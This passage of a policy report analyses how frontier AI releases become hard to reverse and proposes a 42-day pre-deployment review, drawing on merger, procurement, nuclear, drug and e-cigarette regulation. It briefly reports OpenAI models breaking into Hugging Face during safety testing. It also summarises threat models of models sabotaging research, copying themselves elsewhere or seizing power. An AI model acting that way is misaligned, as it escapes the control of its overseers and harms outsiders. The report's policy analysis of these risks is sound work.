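Customers switch models more often than they switch developers. Only 8% of the migrations in Kim's study were to a different provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of teams changed provider in a year, although 81% of large organisations use three or more families of models. These organisations already have alternatives, but they may not have connected them to the systems that would need them. A regulator should therefore expect less resistance to recalling one model than to shutting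 down everything a developer sells.

Prices are less convincing evidence of lock-in. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from mid-2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens (short pieces of text), against $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of their performance. The paper attributes this partly to switching costs, but switching is particularly easy on OpenRouter, so customers may have thought the extra performance was worth the money. Some customers do leave when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

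*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model on OpenRouter grows quickly and levels off within weeks. The reversal inequality assumes that the cost of a recall grows by the same amount every day. If use levels off, much of that cost may level off too. A grave enough danger would then justify a recall even years later, but a reviewer may have only those first weeks to order one for a smaller problem. The cost probably keeps rising more slowly after that, because customers can still build more on a model once their number has stopped growing.

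### Promises made before launch

A developer can also make a release hard to stop by committing to it before the tests are finished. In spring 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. Three people told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet that date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before that testing began. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the team had one week, and one of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

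Outside experts seem to have had about two and a half months with GPT-4o, so the rush didn't affect all of the testing. The accounts also describe haste, but no dangerous result that managers ignored. Such a result would have been stronger evidence that the release date was fixed regardless of the test results.

Moonshot's promise to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November is a more recent case. Once a company has publicly named a date, a delay disappoints customers and invites questions, so a reviewer who wants more time has to ask the company for something embarrassing. This is a weak form of the commitment in Schelling's example of a car stalled on a bridge. But the announcement also told every reviewer when the weights would come out, which was better than keeping the date secret and gave more notice than California or New York requires.

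Developers can also drop a launch date when they want to, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Launch dates therefore can't be very firm, at least when the company itself has doubts.

Contracts and capital spending are harder to tie to a particular launch. A developer that has contracted to supply a named model by June will owe something if it is late, but it can meet a contract for "our best available model" with the old one. The expense of new data centres gives a developer a strong reason to sell something, but not necessarily the model under review. Suppose idle servers cost it $10 million a day. A 28-day hold would then cost $280 million if the servers had nothing else to do, but almost nothing if customers kept them busy with the previous model.

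### Commitments made without any launch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, gives three reasons why the risk can start before customers get the model, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Someone could steal its weights. Employees could secretly misuse it. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended while the company was training it or using it internally, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other machines. Testing just before public release comes too late for any of these.

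METR adds that training is in one sense harder to reverse than release. A developer can end the danger from customers' misuse by taking a hosted model offline, and the danger from internal use by stopping its staff from using the model. But somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist, so the company has to keep guarding a model it may never sell.

By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face on their own while the company was testing their safety. A rule that only required tests before release wouldn't have prevented this, because the company was already running them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote on X that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Axios reported.

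Internal use can also speed up development of the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company whose models automate its research could pull further and further ahead of its rivals. If a model makes research 50% faster and its developer uses it for 100 days before launch, the company will have done 150 days' worth of research by launch day. A regulator can then recall the model, but the company keeps the 50 extra days of progress.

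The size of this effect is uncertain, and the law mostly focuses on other issues. Apollo's researchers examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. California's later definition excludes internal use. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) also calls for safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view.

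### Is public release the wrong moment to review?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that holding back a public release might even make matters worse if the danger begins inside the company. Its main concern is an AI that could seize power for itself or a small group of people. A company would use one model to build a more capable successor, whose goals would depend on the model that built it. By the time anyone debated releasing the successor, it would probably be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, a delay would leave the public, outside researchers and most officials forming their views from an older model.

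The author tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the author would prefer that companies reverse the usual order and release them to the public before using them for that research.

The post acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, for instance by people seeking help with a biological weapon. Public release also lets other developers use the model to speed up their own research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside. The author thinks the benefits of release outweigh these problems but isn't confident.

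Claude Mythos fits the argument well. Anthropic began using a first version internally on 24 February 2026, 105 days before Fable 5 reached the public. Until then, the company had abilities that most people could at best read about. The GPT-4o update that flattered users supports another part of the argument, because within three days, ordinary use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests and trials had missed.

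But people can learn about a model without having access to it. METR recommends that companies disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they haven't released. The blog post responds that limiting access to a selected few loses most of the benefits of public release, but presents this as a guess. The argument is also much weaker for open weights, which would stay in circulation even if public use revealed a serious danger.

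How much a review delays public release depends on when it starts. Adding a 28-day hold to the end of those 105 days would have widened the gap between Anthropic and the public by about a quarter. If evaluators had instead received the first version of Mythos on 24 February, a 28-day test would have ended on 24 March, before the company announced the model. That test wouldn't have delayed public release, although evaluators would still have needed to check the final version and its safeguards. So the objection is a good argument against shelving a finished model for months, but not against testing a model while the company is already using it.

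Hobbhahn's claim also goes too far if it means that release no longer matters. The break-in at Hugging Face proves that a model can harm outsiders before its launch, but one incident can't show that such harm is now a larger danger than misuse by the public. METR says testing before release is probably necessary, but not sufficient.

### Which commitments bind fastest and hardest

The table ranks the sources of lock-in by how firmly they bind, from the hardest to undo to the easiest.

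| Source of lock-in | When it starts to bind | How firmly it binds | What can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | As soon as others download them | Almost completely | Orders to hosting companies; better defences against misuse |
| Internal use | Often months before release | Completely for research already done; much less for further use | Stopping internal use; guarding the weights |
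| Reliance on a hosted model | Within weeks, for minor problems | Moderately, and it can fade within months | Notice; a good replacement |
| Announced dates, contracts and spending | Before launch | Weakly | The developer's willingness to wait; income from older models |

The order of the top two is debatable. Published weights come first because their effect is certain, while the importance of internal use depends on how much a model speeds up research. If models come to do most of a developer's research, internal use should move to the top, since it would make a deployment hard to undo before outside reviewers had seen the model. Reliance would also move up for a model that hospitals or power companies had used for years, though nobody has yet faced that case.

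## How other industries stopped action from outrunning review

Companies were acting faster than their reviewers long before anyone released an AI model. Merging firms closed deals before US officials heard about them, and European public bodies signed contracts before losing bidders could object. Lawmakers responded with mandatory waiting periods, penalties and deadlines, some of which worked much better than others.

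### Mergers

The US government can sue to stop a merger that would reduce competition. But until the late 1970s, according to Cary, a former senior FTC official, companies could negotiate and complete a merger in secret, and officials often found out from the newspapers.

The most notorious case began when El Paso Natural Gas, California's only supplier of out-of-state gas, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which wanted to sell gas there too. The Justice Department sued, and seven years later it won in the U.S. Supreme Court (*United States v. El Paso Gas Co*, 1964). The Court told El Paso to give up the company "without delay", but El Paso took another ten years to do so. By the FTC's count, the case went to the Supreme Court eight times over the 17 years. Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's competition bureau, cites an estimate that El Paso made $10 million a year while it kept the company,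 or about $170 million in all.

El Paso's fait accompli was profitable even though the government never accepted it. The company lost in court but kept the profits it made during the litigation, so its lawyers had a strong reason to prolong the case.

Other merger cases went little better. Baer reports that the government challenged 167 mergers between 1956 and 1971 but asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50. Such a court order keeps things as they are during a case. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly that period. But by the time it won, the merged companies had usually combined their staff, technology and brands, and the acquired company was hard to rebuild. The economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he studied. In three of the four cases that turned out well, officials had stopped the merger before it was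 completed.

The FTC tried requiring advance notice in 1969. It had no power to make the companies wait, however, so they could complete the merger while officials were still gathering evidence. Congress supplied that power in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* (2011) sets out the procedure for mergers above a certain size:

1. Both companies notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. A cash offer to a company's shareholders has a shorter wait of 15 days.
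2. Before the wait ends, either agency can demand more information. Lawyers call this a "second request".
3. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have answered. The period was 20 days until Congress lengthened it in 2000.
4. An agency that still objects has to ask a court to block the merger. If neither agency does so, the companies can go ahead, although the government keeps the right to sue later.

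The second request gives companies a reason to cooperate. Suppose an agency sends one on day 30. A company that answers in 20 days can close its deal on day 80, but one that takes 100 days has to wait until day 160. Withholding evidence, which gained companies time before the Act, now delays their deals.

Companies that jump the gun face a fine for each day of the violation, capped at $10,000 in the 2011 edition of the Code. El Paso's estimated profit was about $27,400 a day, so that fine alone wouldn't have deterred it. Inflation adjustments have since raised the cap, but penalties remain modest for large companies. The record is $5.6 million, which three oil producers agreed to pay for coordinating their businesses before they were allowed to, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025). The Act probably relies more on the agencies'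 ability to go to court while the merging companies are still separate than on fines.

#### Did the wait make a difference?

Baer's favourite example is another gas deal. In 1995 Questar, which had a monopoly on carrying gas to Salt Lake City, tried to buy half of Kern River, its only potential competitor. The FTC investigated before the deal could close, found that the possibility of competition was already lowering prices, and decided to seek an injunction. The companies dropped the deal within months. But Baer was defending his own agency's work, and a single case he chose can't show what happened to mergers in general.

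A 2001 change in the law offers better evidence. Congress raised the main size threshold for merger notification from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). Mergers between those sizes remained as open to challenge as before, but companies no longer had to report them.

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared these newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, and mergers between competitors, which are more likely to be harmful, with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Nothing similar happened among the larger deals. Firms therefore attempted more mergers, in addition to escaping punishment for those they would have attempted anyway. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable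 mergers*, Wollmann adds that many companies seem to have kept the terms of their exempt deals quiet to avoid attracting attention.

A rise in mergers between competitors doesn't prove harm. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* looked for harm in American dialysis clinics, where ownership changed about 4,000 times between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report roughly half of these deals, and the rest were exempt. The FTC forced companies to sell clinics in up to 90% of the reported deals that would have left a local market highly concentrated. It almost never did so in exempt deals, even when they created a local monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

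Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government an extra $10 million. The estimate depends on his model of how clinics compete and the value he puts on a year of life, and it leaves out the companies' compliance costs. But the benefits could be far smaller and still exceed the costs.

Exempt mergers skip both the notice and the waiting period, so Wollmann's studies can't separate the effects of the two. He concludes that agencies mainly lack timely information. The FTC's experience after 1969 suggests that information isn't enough when companies can close a deal the next day.

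Companies still look for ways around the rule. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, took a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and agreed to hire its key employees. It didn't buy Groq's shares or assets, and the companies apparently made no filing. In a letter discussed in HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. Under the merger rules, officials must disregard arrangements that companies adopt to avoid review, but they would have to prove that purpose after the employees had moved.

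Mergers resemble AI releases in that customers and staff adapt to the change, which makes it harder to reverse. But a merger usually has one closing date, whereas a developer can keep changing a model after release. Merger reviewers can also learn much of what they need from company documents and customer interviews, but no one can find all of a new model's dangerous abilities by reading its developer's documents.

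### Public contracts

Losing bidders for European public contracts used to have very little time to challenge an authority's choice of supplier. Courts could often cancel the choice before the authority signed a contract, but after that the bidder might get only damages. An authority that expected a challenge therefore had a reason to sign quickly. The European Parliament's summary of the later reform describes authorities that rushed to sign to make a disputed decision irreversible, a practice lawyers called the "race to signature".

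An Austrian ministry chose a supplier for an electronic motorway system and signed the contract the same day. The losing bidders, including Alcatel, learned of it from the press. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled in the case that bidders must have a chance to get such a decision set aside before the contract is signed, regardless of whether they can claim damages later.

Directive 2007/66/EC normally requires a public authority to wait before signing a contract with the winning bidder. The wait is at least 10 days if the authority told the bidders its decision electronically, or 15 if it told them by post. If a bidder challenges the decision in time, the authority has to keep waiting at least until the reviewing body has ruled on the challenge or on whether to extend the suspension.

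The standstill only has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem and object, because an objection extends the wait until the review is finished. If a bidder objects on day 8 and a court needs another 40 days to decide, the authority waits 48 days, but it waits only 10 if nobody objects. A fixed standstill long enough for the court to decide would delay every contract by 48 days.

The directive also reduces the benefit of signing early. National review bodies must be able to declare a contract ineffective if the authority illegally awarded it without advertising it. They must also be able to do so if the authority ignored the standstill, deprived a bidder of the chance to challenge the decision in time, and broke other rules that affected the bidder's chances. They can let the contract stand for overriding reasons of general interest, but must then fine the authority or shorten the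 contract. The cost of delay or of finding another supplier doesn't normally count as such a reason.

A few contracts need no standstill. If there was only one bidder, a wait would serve no purpose because no one else is left to object, according to the directive's text on EUR-Lex. Countries can also drop the standstill for some purchases under framework agreements, which fix general terms in advance so that authorities can order quickly, if their courts can void contracts that break certain rules. The wait and the power to void a contract can partly replace each other.

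The European Commission evaluated the system in 2017 and concluded that the rules largely met their objectives, according to a European Parliament (2017) summary. According to the Commission's report, reproduced by EU Monitor, the standstill made challenges brought before a contract is signed substantially more effective. Challengers most often asked for a decision to be set aside, which is the remedy the standstill protects. In a public consultation, about 81% of respondents thought the rules had made procurement more transparent, and about 82% thought the rules gave authorities more incentive to follow the law.

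These figures are based on opinions, and the Commission was judging a law it had proposed. A stronger test would compare how often illegal awards survived before and after the reform, or in countries that adopted standstills at different times. The evaluation still shows that authorities can keep making purchases under a compulsory wait without most of the people involved wanting to abolish it.

The race to signature is probably the clearest fait accompli among these cases, because some authorities hurried to sign contracts specifically to defeat review. It is much less clear that AI developers do this. Procurement also has losing bidders, who know about the decision and can gain from challenging it. An AI developer's rivals may welcome a delay to its model, but they usually can't test the model before release, and the people a dangerous model would hurt don't yet know that it will affect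 them.

### A reactor built before the final safety decision

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company asked the US Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build an experimental reactor about 35 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers were noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to operate. The commission issued a provisional construction permit in August anyway, without a public hearing, and put off deciding whether the company could run the reactor until it had seen a final report on the hazards.

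Three trade unions objected. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. According to the opinion published by Justia, an appeals court had said yes and thought it "plainly probable, in a high degree," that a company with a construction permit would end up with an operating licence.

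The Supreme Court reversed the decision seven to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended two steps. Before construction, the commission needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. Before operation, it had to make a definite finding about the actual reactor. Brennan thought this was sensible because reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve some of the problems during construction.

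The unions feared that the commission would be reluctant to waste an enormous investment. Brennan answered that the law forbade the commission from considering the investment, as the company conceded, and the court refused to assume that the commission would break the law. The company was building at its own risk and knew that it might never get a licence. Even with a licence, it would have to increase the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each one.

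Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He argued that the safety finding had to come before construction, because once a company had spent millions, the momentum would favour the company over the public. That momentum would come partly from the wish to save the investment, but also because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the law in 1954.

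The justices were partly arguing about different things, since Brennan described what the commission was allowed to consider and Douglas predicted what would influence it. An official can sincerely follow a rule against counting the investment and still read an ambiguous safety report more generously once the plant is standing. But Brennan could point out that the industry had complained to Congress about the risk of building a plant and then being refused a licence, so companies evidently didn't think a licence was automatic.

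Later events support both sides. The commission licensed the reactor, Fermi 1, for low-power operation in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, but the plant got its licence later that year after an appeal and more hearings. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio abandoned it as a nuclear plant in 1984, when it was almost complete, after regulators had halted work over construction faults. These cases can't show how much existing construction influences regulators, because nobody knows what they would have decided about the same designs if nothing had been built.

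The D.C. Circuit (1972) later took Douglas's concern seriously under a different law. It told the commission to consider whether further spending on a plant might affect the outcome of an unfinished environmental review, and said this should be "a paramount consideration" in deciding whether to suspend construction. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction begins. Regulators then check that the finished plant matches what they approved. The combined licence helps both investors and the public, because they find out whether the design is acceptable before the money is spent.

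Training a frontier model is a little like building the reactor, since the developer spends most of the money before anyone can examine the finished product. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that this spending doesn't always lead to release. The comparison fails if the model is already dangerous during training or internal use, because an unfuelled reactor can't melt down while the commission decides.

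### Medicines and the pressure of a deadline

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because they were mislabeled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

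In 1938, Congress began requiring companies to apply to the FDA before they sold a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a slow reviewer could let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing. Thalidomide nearly reached the US market this way. Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still asking for evidence when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

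Kelsey's delay kept thalidomide off the American market, but Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it described as research, and some of their patients were pregnant. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for such trials and abolished automatic approval, so companies have since had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

Requiring FDA approval before sale kept unreviewed drugs off the market but left patients waiting for useful ones, sometimes for years. In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviews and hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to deadlines, initially 12 months for most applications and 6 for urgent ones. A drug still can't go on sale if the FDA misses a deadline, but the agency has good reason not to miss many, since Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

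In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before drug-review deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times to see which later had safety problems.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
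|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high. If, hypothetically, 1% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, about 5.3% of those approved just before a deadline would be, but the confidence interval would allow anything from 1.3% to about 22%. Because withdrawals are so rare, the direction of the difference in risk is much more certain than its size.

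FDA officials disputed the study's data and analysis in a letter to the journal later that year, and Carpenter's team defended its conclusion. Even with perfect data, the study couldn't prove that haste caused the problems, because the FDA didn't assign approval dates at random. Reviewers might approve the safest drugs quickly and use all the available time on the difficult ones, which would then cause more problems later even if nobody had rushed.

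The weakness in that explanation is that drugs approved after the deadline took even longer, so if difficulty were the whole cause, they should do at least as badly. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also found signs in FDA advisory committee records that deadlines might cut short the last stage of discussion. Overall, the evidence makes it fairly likely that deadlines lead to some worse decisions. It doesn't show that deadlines do more harm than good, because the study didn't count the patients who benefited from getting a safe drug earlier.

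The FDA was free to reject drugs or ask for more data in the last weeks before a deadline, and it sometimes did. So any damage came from pressure to reach a decision, even though the law no longer treated silence as approval. A 30-day review of AI models could easily create the same pressure.

Drug approval is an imperfect template for AI in other respects. NYU Stern points out that scientists can test a compound with a known formula, whereas an AI model's behavior depends on further training, what users do and which systems it connects to. AI tests are also less mature, except perhaps for hacking, where it's relatively easy to check whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. And a drug trial can last years, by which time several newer models would have replaced the one under review.

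### E-cigarettes that stayed on sale

American e-cigarettes show what can happen when a regulator has the power to make companies wait but doesn't use it. A 2009 law requires FDA authorization before a company can sell a new tobacco product. The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in August 2016, when thousands of products were already on sale. Removing them all would have been disruptive and might have sent some users back to cigarettes, so the FDA let companies keep selling existing products while they prepared applications. In 2017 it postponed the application deadline to August 2022.

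Juul, a small device that delivers a lot of nicotine, went on sale in June 2015. By late 2018 it accounted for roughly three-quarters of US retail sales of e-cigarettes. Government surveys found that the share of high-school students who had used any e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. This rise happened while the FDA was letting companies sell e-cigarettes it hadn't reviewed. Other products contributed, and surveys alone can't establish how much of the rise Juul caused.

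Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal court ordered the FDA to bring the deadline forward. After a delay for the pandemic, applications were due by 9 September 2020. The FDA received applications covering more than 6 million products, most of them small variations in flavour and strength. Within a year it had rejected the great majority, but it had not decided on Juul, the most important product.

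| Date | What happened to Juul |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | The product goes on sale |
| July 2020 | Juul applies for authorization |
| 23 June 2022 | The FDA refuses and orders the product off the market |
| 24 June 2022 | A federal appeals court temporarily blocks the order |
| 5 July 2022 | The FDA suspends its own order to review the science further |
| June 2024 | The FDA withdraws the refusal and reopens the application |
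| July 2025 | The FDA authorises the device and its tobacco and menthol refills |

Juul sold its products for ten years before the FDA gave it permission, and the FDA had its application for five of those years. The FDA did order Juul to leave the market during that time, but the order was in force for about a day.

The record doesn't establish that Juul had become too big to remove. The FDA refused permission in 2022 because it found some of the toxicology data insufficient or contradictory, including data on chemicals that might leak from the refills. Juul replied that the FDA had overlooked more than 6,000 pages of its evidence. When the FDA later authorised the product, it judged that the benefit to adults who switched from cigarettes outweighed the risk to young people, far fewer of whom were using e-cigarettes by then. If that judgement was right, the refusal was a mistake, and enforcing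 it would have done harm.

The long wait did harm whether or not the final decision was right. If Juul was unacceptable in 2018, the FDA left it on sale while millions of teenagers were using e-cigarettes. The company and its adult customers, meanwhile, spent years not knowing whether it would stay on sale, even if it was acceptable. A review before launch would arguably have had less evidence, because much of the evidence about who used Juul came from its sale. The FDA learned from that sale, as the regulator does in Gans's model, but was badly placed to act on what it learned.

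Of these cases, e-cigarettes most resemble the release of hosted AI models today. Companies sold their products before review, customers came to depend on them, and the FDA then had to justify taking them away. However, nicotine addiction is much stronger than most people's attachment to a chatbot. An AI developer can also switch off a hosted model within hours, whereas the FDA had to worry about stock in thousands of shops.

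### Where review kept its force

The cases differ most in what the law lets a party do before the review ends and in what happens if the reviewer takes too long.

| Case | During the review | If the reviewer is late | Risk of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers above the size threshold | The companies can't merge | They can merge, but the government can still sue | Daily fines and a court case |
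| EU public contracts | The authority can't sign | After a challenge, it keeps waiting; without one, it can sign | A court can void the contract |
| Fermi 1 reactor | The company can build but not operate | It keeps waiting | Losing its investment |
| US medicines since 1962 | The company can't sell the drug | It keeps waiting | Seizure and prosecution |
| E-cigarettes on sale by August 2016 | The company can keep selling | It keeps selling | An order to stop, possibly years later |

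Review was strongest where the law stopped the step that would have been hardest to undo. Merger law lets companies plan and negotiate but stops them from closing the deal, and procurement law lets an authority choose a supplier but stops it from signing the contract. Juul's makers faced no such barrier. The reactor permit did block the most dangerous step, operation, but it let the company make the investment that Douglas thought would bias the decision.

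It must also be possible to extend a waiting period when there is a reason. A second request extends the wait in a merger, as a bidder's challenge does in procurement and Kelsey's demands for a complete application did in her review. This lets most parties proceed fairly quickly. According to Baer, well over half of the mergers reported to the US agencies got permission to close early, usually after about 15 days. A fixed period long enough for Questar's merger would have delayed those mergers unnecessarily.

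Reviewers need enough staff and a clear division of work to use the time they have. In the mid-1990s, when both US merger agencies wanted to examine the same merger, they spent an average of more than 17 of their first 30 days deciding which of them would do it. New procedures cut this to about 10 days, and the share of mergers that needed a second request fell. The drug-deadline study suggests that a deadline can also lead reviewers to approve something too soon.

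Whether a penalty removes the benefit of going first seems to matter more than its size. A power to void a contract removes that benefit directly. A fine of $10,000 a day wouldn't have removed it in El Paso's case, though a waiting period would have left El Paso with no illegal profit to protect. Brennan's rule that regulators must ignore sunk investment has the same purpose, as does the procurement directive's rule against counting the ordinary cost of starting again. Such rules are hard to enforce because nobody can observe how much the thought of an empty power station influenced an official.

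Lawmakers may get the coverage of a review requirement wrong more often than any other feature. Small mergers between competitors multiplied after Congress exempted them, and Merrell supplied thalidomide under the rules for research. In both cases, companies did more of what the law allowed without review. The exemption for e-cigarettes already on sale was broader than either, since it covered the whole existing market.

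Wollmann's merger studies are the closest these industries come to a controlled trial of compulsory waiting, because the law changed suddenly for some deals and not for others. The studies give good reason to think that companies behave differently when they know someone will review their plans before they can act. The evidence from procurement and e-cigarettes is weaker, but it also suggests that the power to undo an action later was a poor substitute for a mandatory wait of a few weeks before it.

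## Review designs that put authorization before deployment

Frontier developers could follow a rule much like the one for merging companies, which notify the reviewer, wait a few weeks, and go ahead if nobody objects. Lawmakers would have to decide which models the rule covers, what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline, and many smaller details that companies could exploit. Several bills and proposals settle some of these details, but few would make a developer wait.

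### Which models to review

The usual trigger for review is the computing power used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows how many operations it used before anyone has tested the model. But training methods improve, so the threshold goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in three years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and escape review. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

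Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its *Advanced AI Framework*, and accepts that a capability threshold may make more sense later. A capability threshold is difficult to apply because someone has to test a model before knowing whether the law requires it to be tested. A law could use both thresholds in turn. Models above the computing threshold would require notice and a light test lasting a few days, and a worrying result would lead to the full review.

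Most proposals also exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's would cover developers that annually earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, 2026). A revenue test alone would miss a start-up that had spent billions on a dangerous model but not yet sold anything.

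Requiring that start-up to undergo review puts it at a disadvantage. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) warns that audits and evaluations act as a "tollbooth" just when a start-up reaches the frontier. Waiting also hurts newcomers more than established companies, which can sell their older models in the meantime. A start-up with no other product and costs of $1 million a day would spend $42 million during a six-week review. Early submission and public funding for the tests would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

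Review rules also need to specify which updates require a new review. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Publishing the weights or adding a feature can count. Anthropic's framework would require new documentation for a model that is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards. This would cover a developer that relaxed a filter more clearly than the Act's definition does.

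Reviewers should compare each update with the last version they fully reviewed. Suppose a rise of 10 points on a hacking test triggers a new review, and a developer makes three updates that each add 4 points. No update adds enough on its own to trigger a review, but the third brings the total rise since the last reviewed version to 12 points, which is enough.

Internal deployment is the hardest review trigger to set. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". A six-week ban on internal use would hold up the developer's research, including its work on safeguards. A light test before most staff get access, followed by a full review while they use the model, would interfere less with that research. If a 42-day review of Claude Mythos had started when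 Anthropic began using the model internally, it would have ended nine weeks before Fable 5's launch, and only a shorter check of the final version would have remained.

### A calendar of 42 days

A full review could fit into six weeks:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives notice and working access to the model |
| 28 | Evaluators finish 20 business days of testing and send the developer their findings |
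| 35 | The developer responds and proposes any fixes |
| 42 | The reviewer approves the release, attaches conditions or refuses, with written reasons |

The developer couldn't release the model until the reviewer had decided, but the reviewer could decide early if the light test found nothing worrying. The review period would start only once the reviewer had working access to the model, and would pause whenever that access failed. A developer that delayed access would then delay its own launch, much as merging companies delay their deal when they are slow to answer an antitrust agency's second request.

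A 30-day limit, the length of the voluntary federal review, leaves almost no time for the last two steps, the developer's response and the decision. If access begins on a Monday, the twentieth business day after that is day 28, also a Monday. The reviewer then has two working days to hear the developer's side, settle any disputed results and write a decision. If access begins on a Friday, day 30 is a Sunday and no working days remain. A reviewer who wanted two weeks for the response and decision would have to finish testing by day 16.

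The one-week response period is long enough to dispute a finding but often too short to fix a flaw. After the June recall, Anthropic took up to 18 days to train and test a new classifier for Fable 5. On day 42, the reviewer could therefore approve a model on the condition that the fix passes a retest.

Tarar's bargaining model suggests that developers will resist giving notice if the reviewer can use the time to prepare an open-ended ban. A fixed end date and a published list of grounds for refusal would make them less likely to resist. The law also has to define what counts as safe enough. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which would be very hard to judge in a week, especially if the developer supplied the estimate of the benefits.

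*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal, offers a more practical standard. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and list the safeguards each level requires. A reviewer would mostly have to check a model's level and whether its safeguards work. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Six months looks optimistic for loss of control, which Khan points out has no accepted measurement.

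### What evaluators need, and who they should be

Twenty business days are of little use to an evaluator who can't run enough tests. A law should therefore guarantee at least:

- the version that the developer plans to release, plus a copy with its safeguards reduced
- enough capacity to finish the planned tests, without sharing one quota among several evaluators
- the developer's own results, and staff who can answer questions about them
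- the right to publish conclusions, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker

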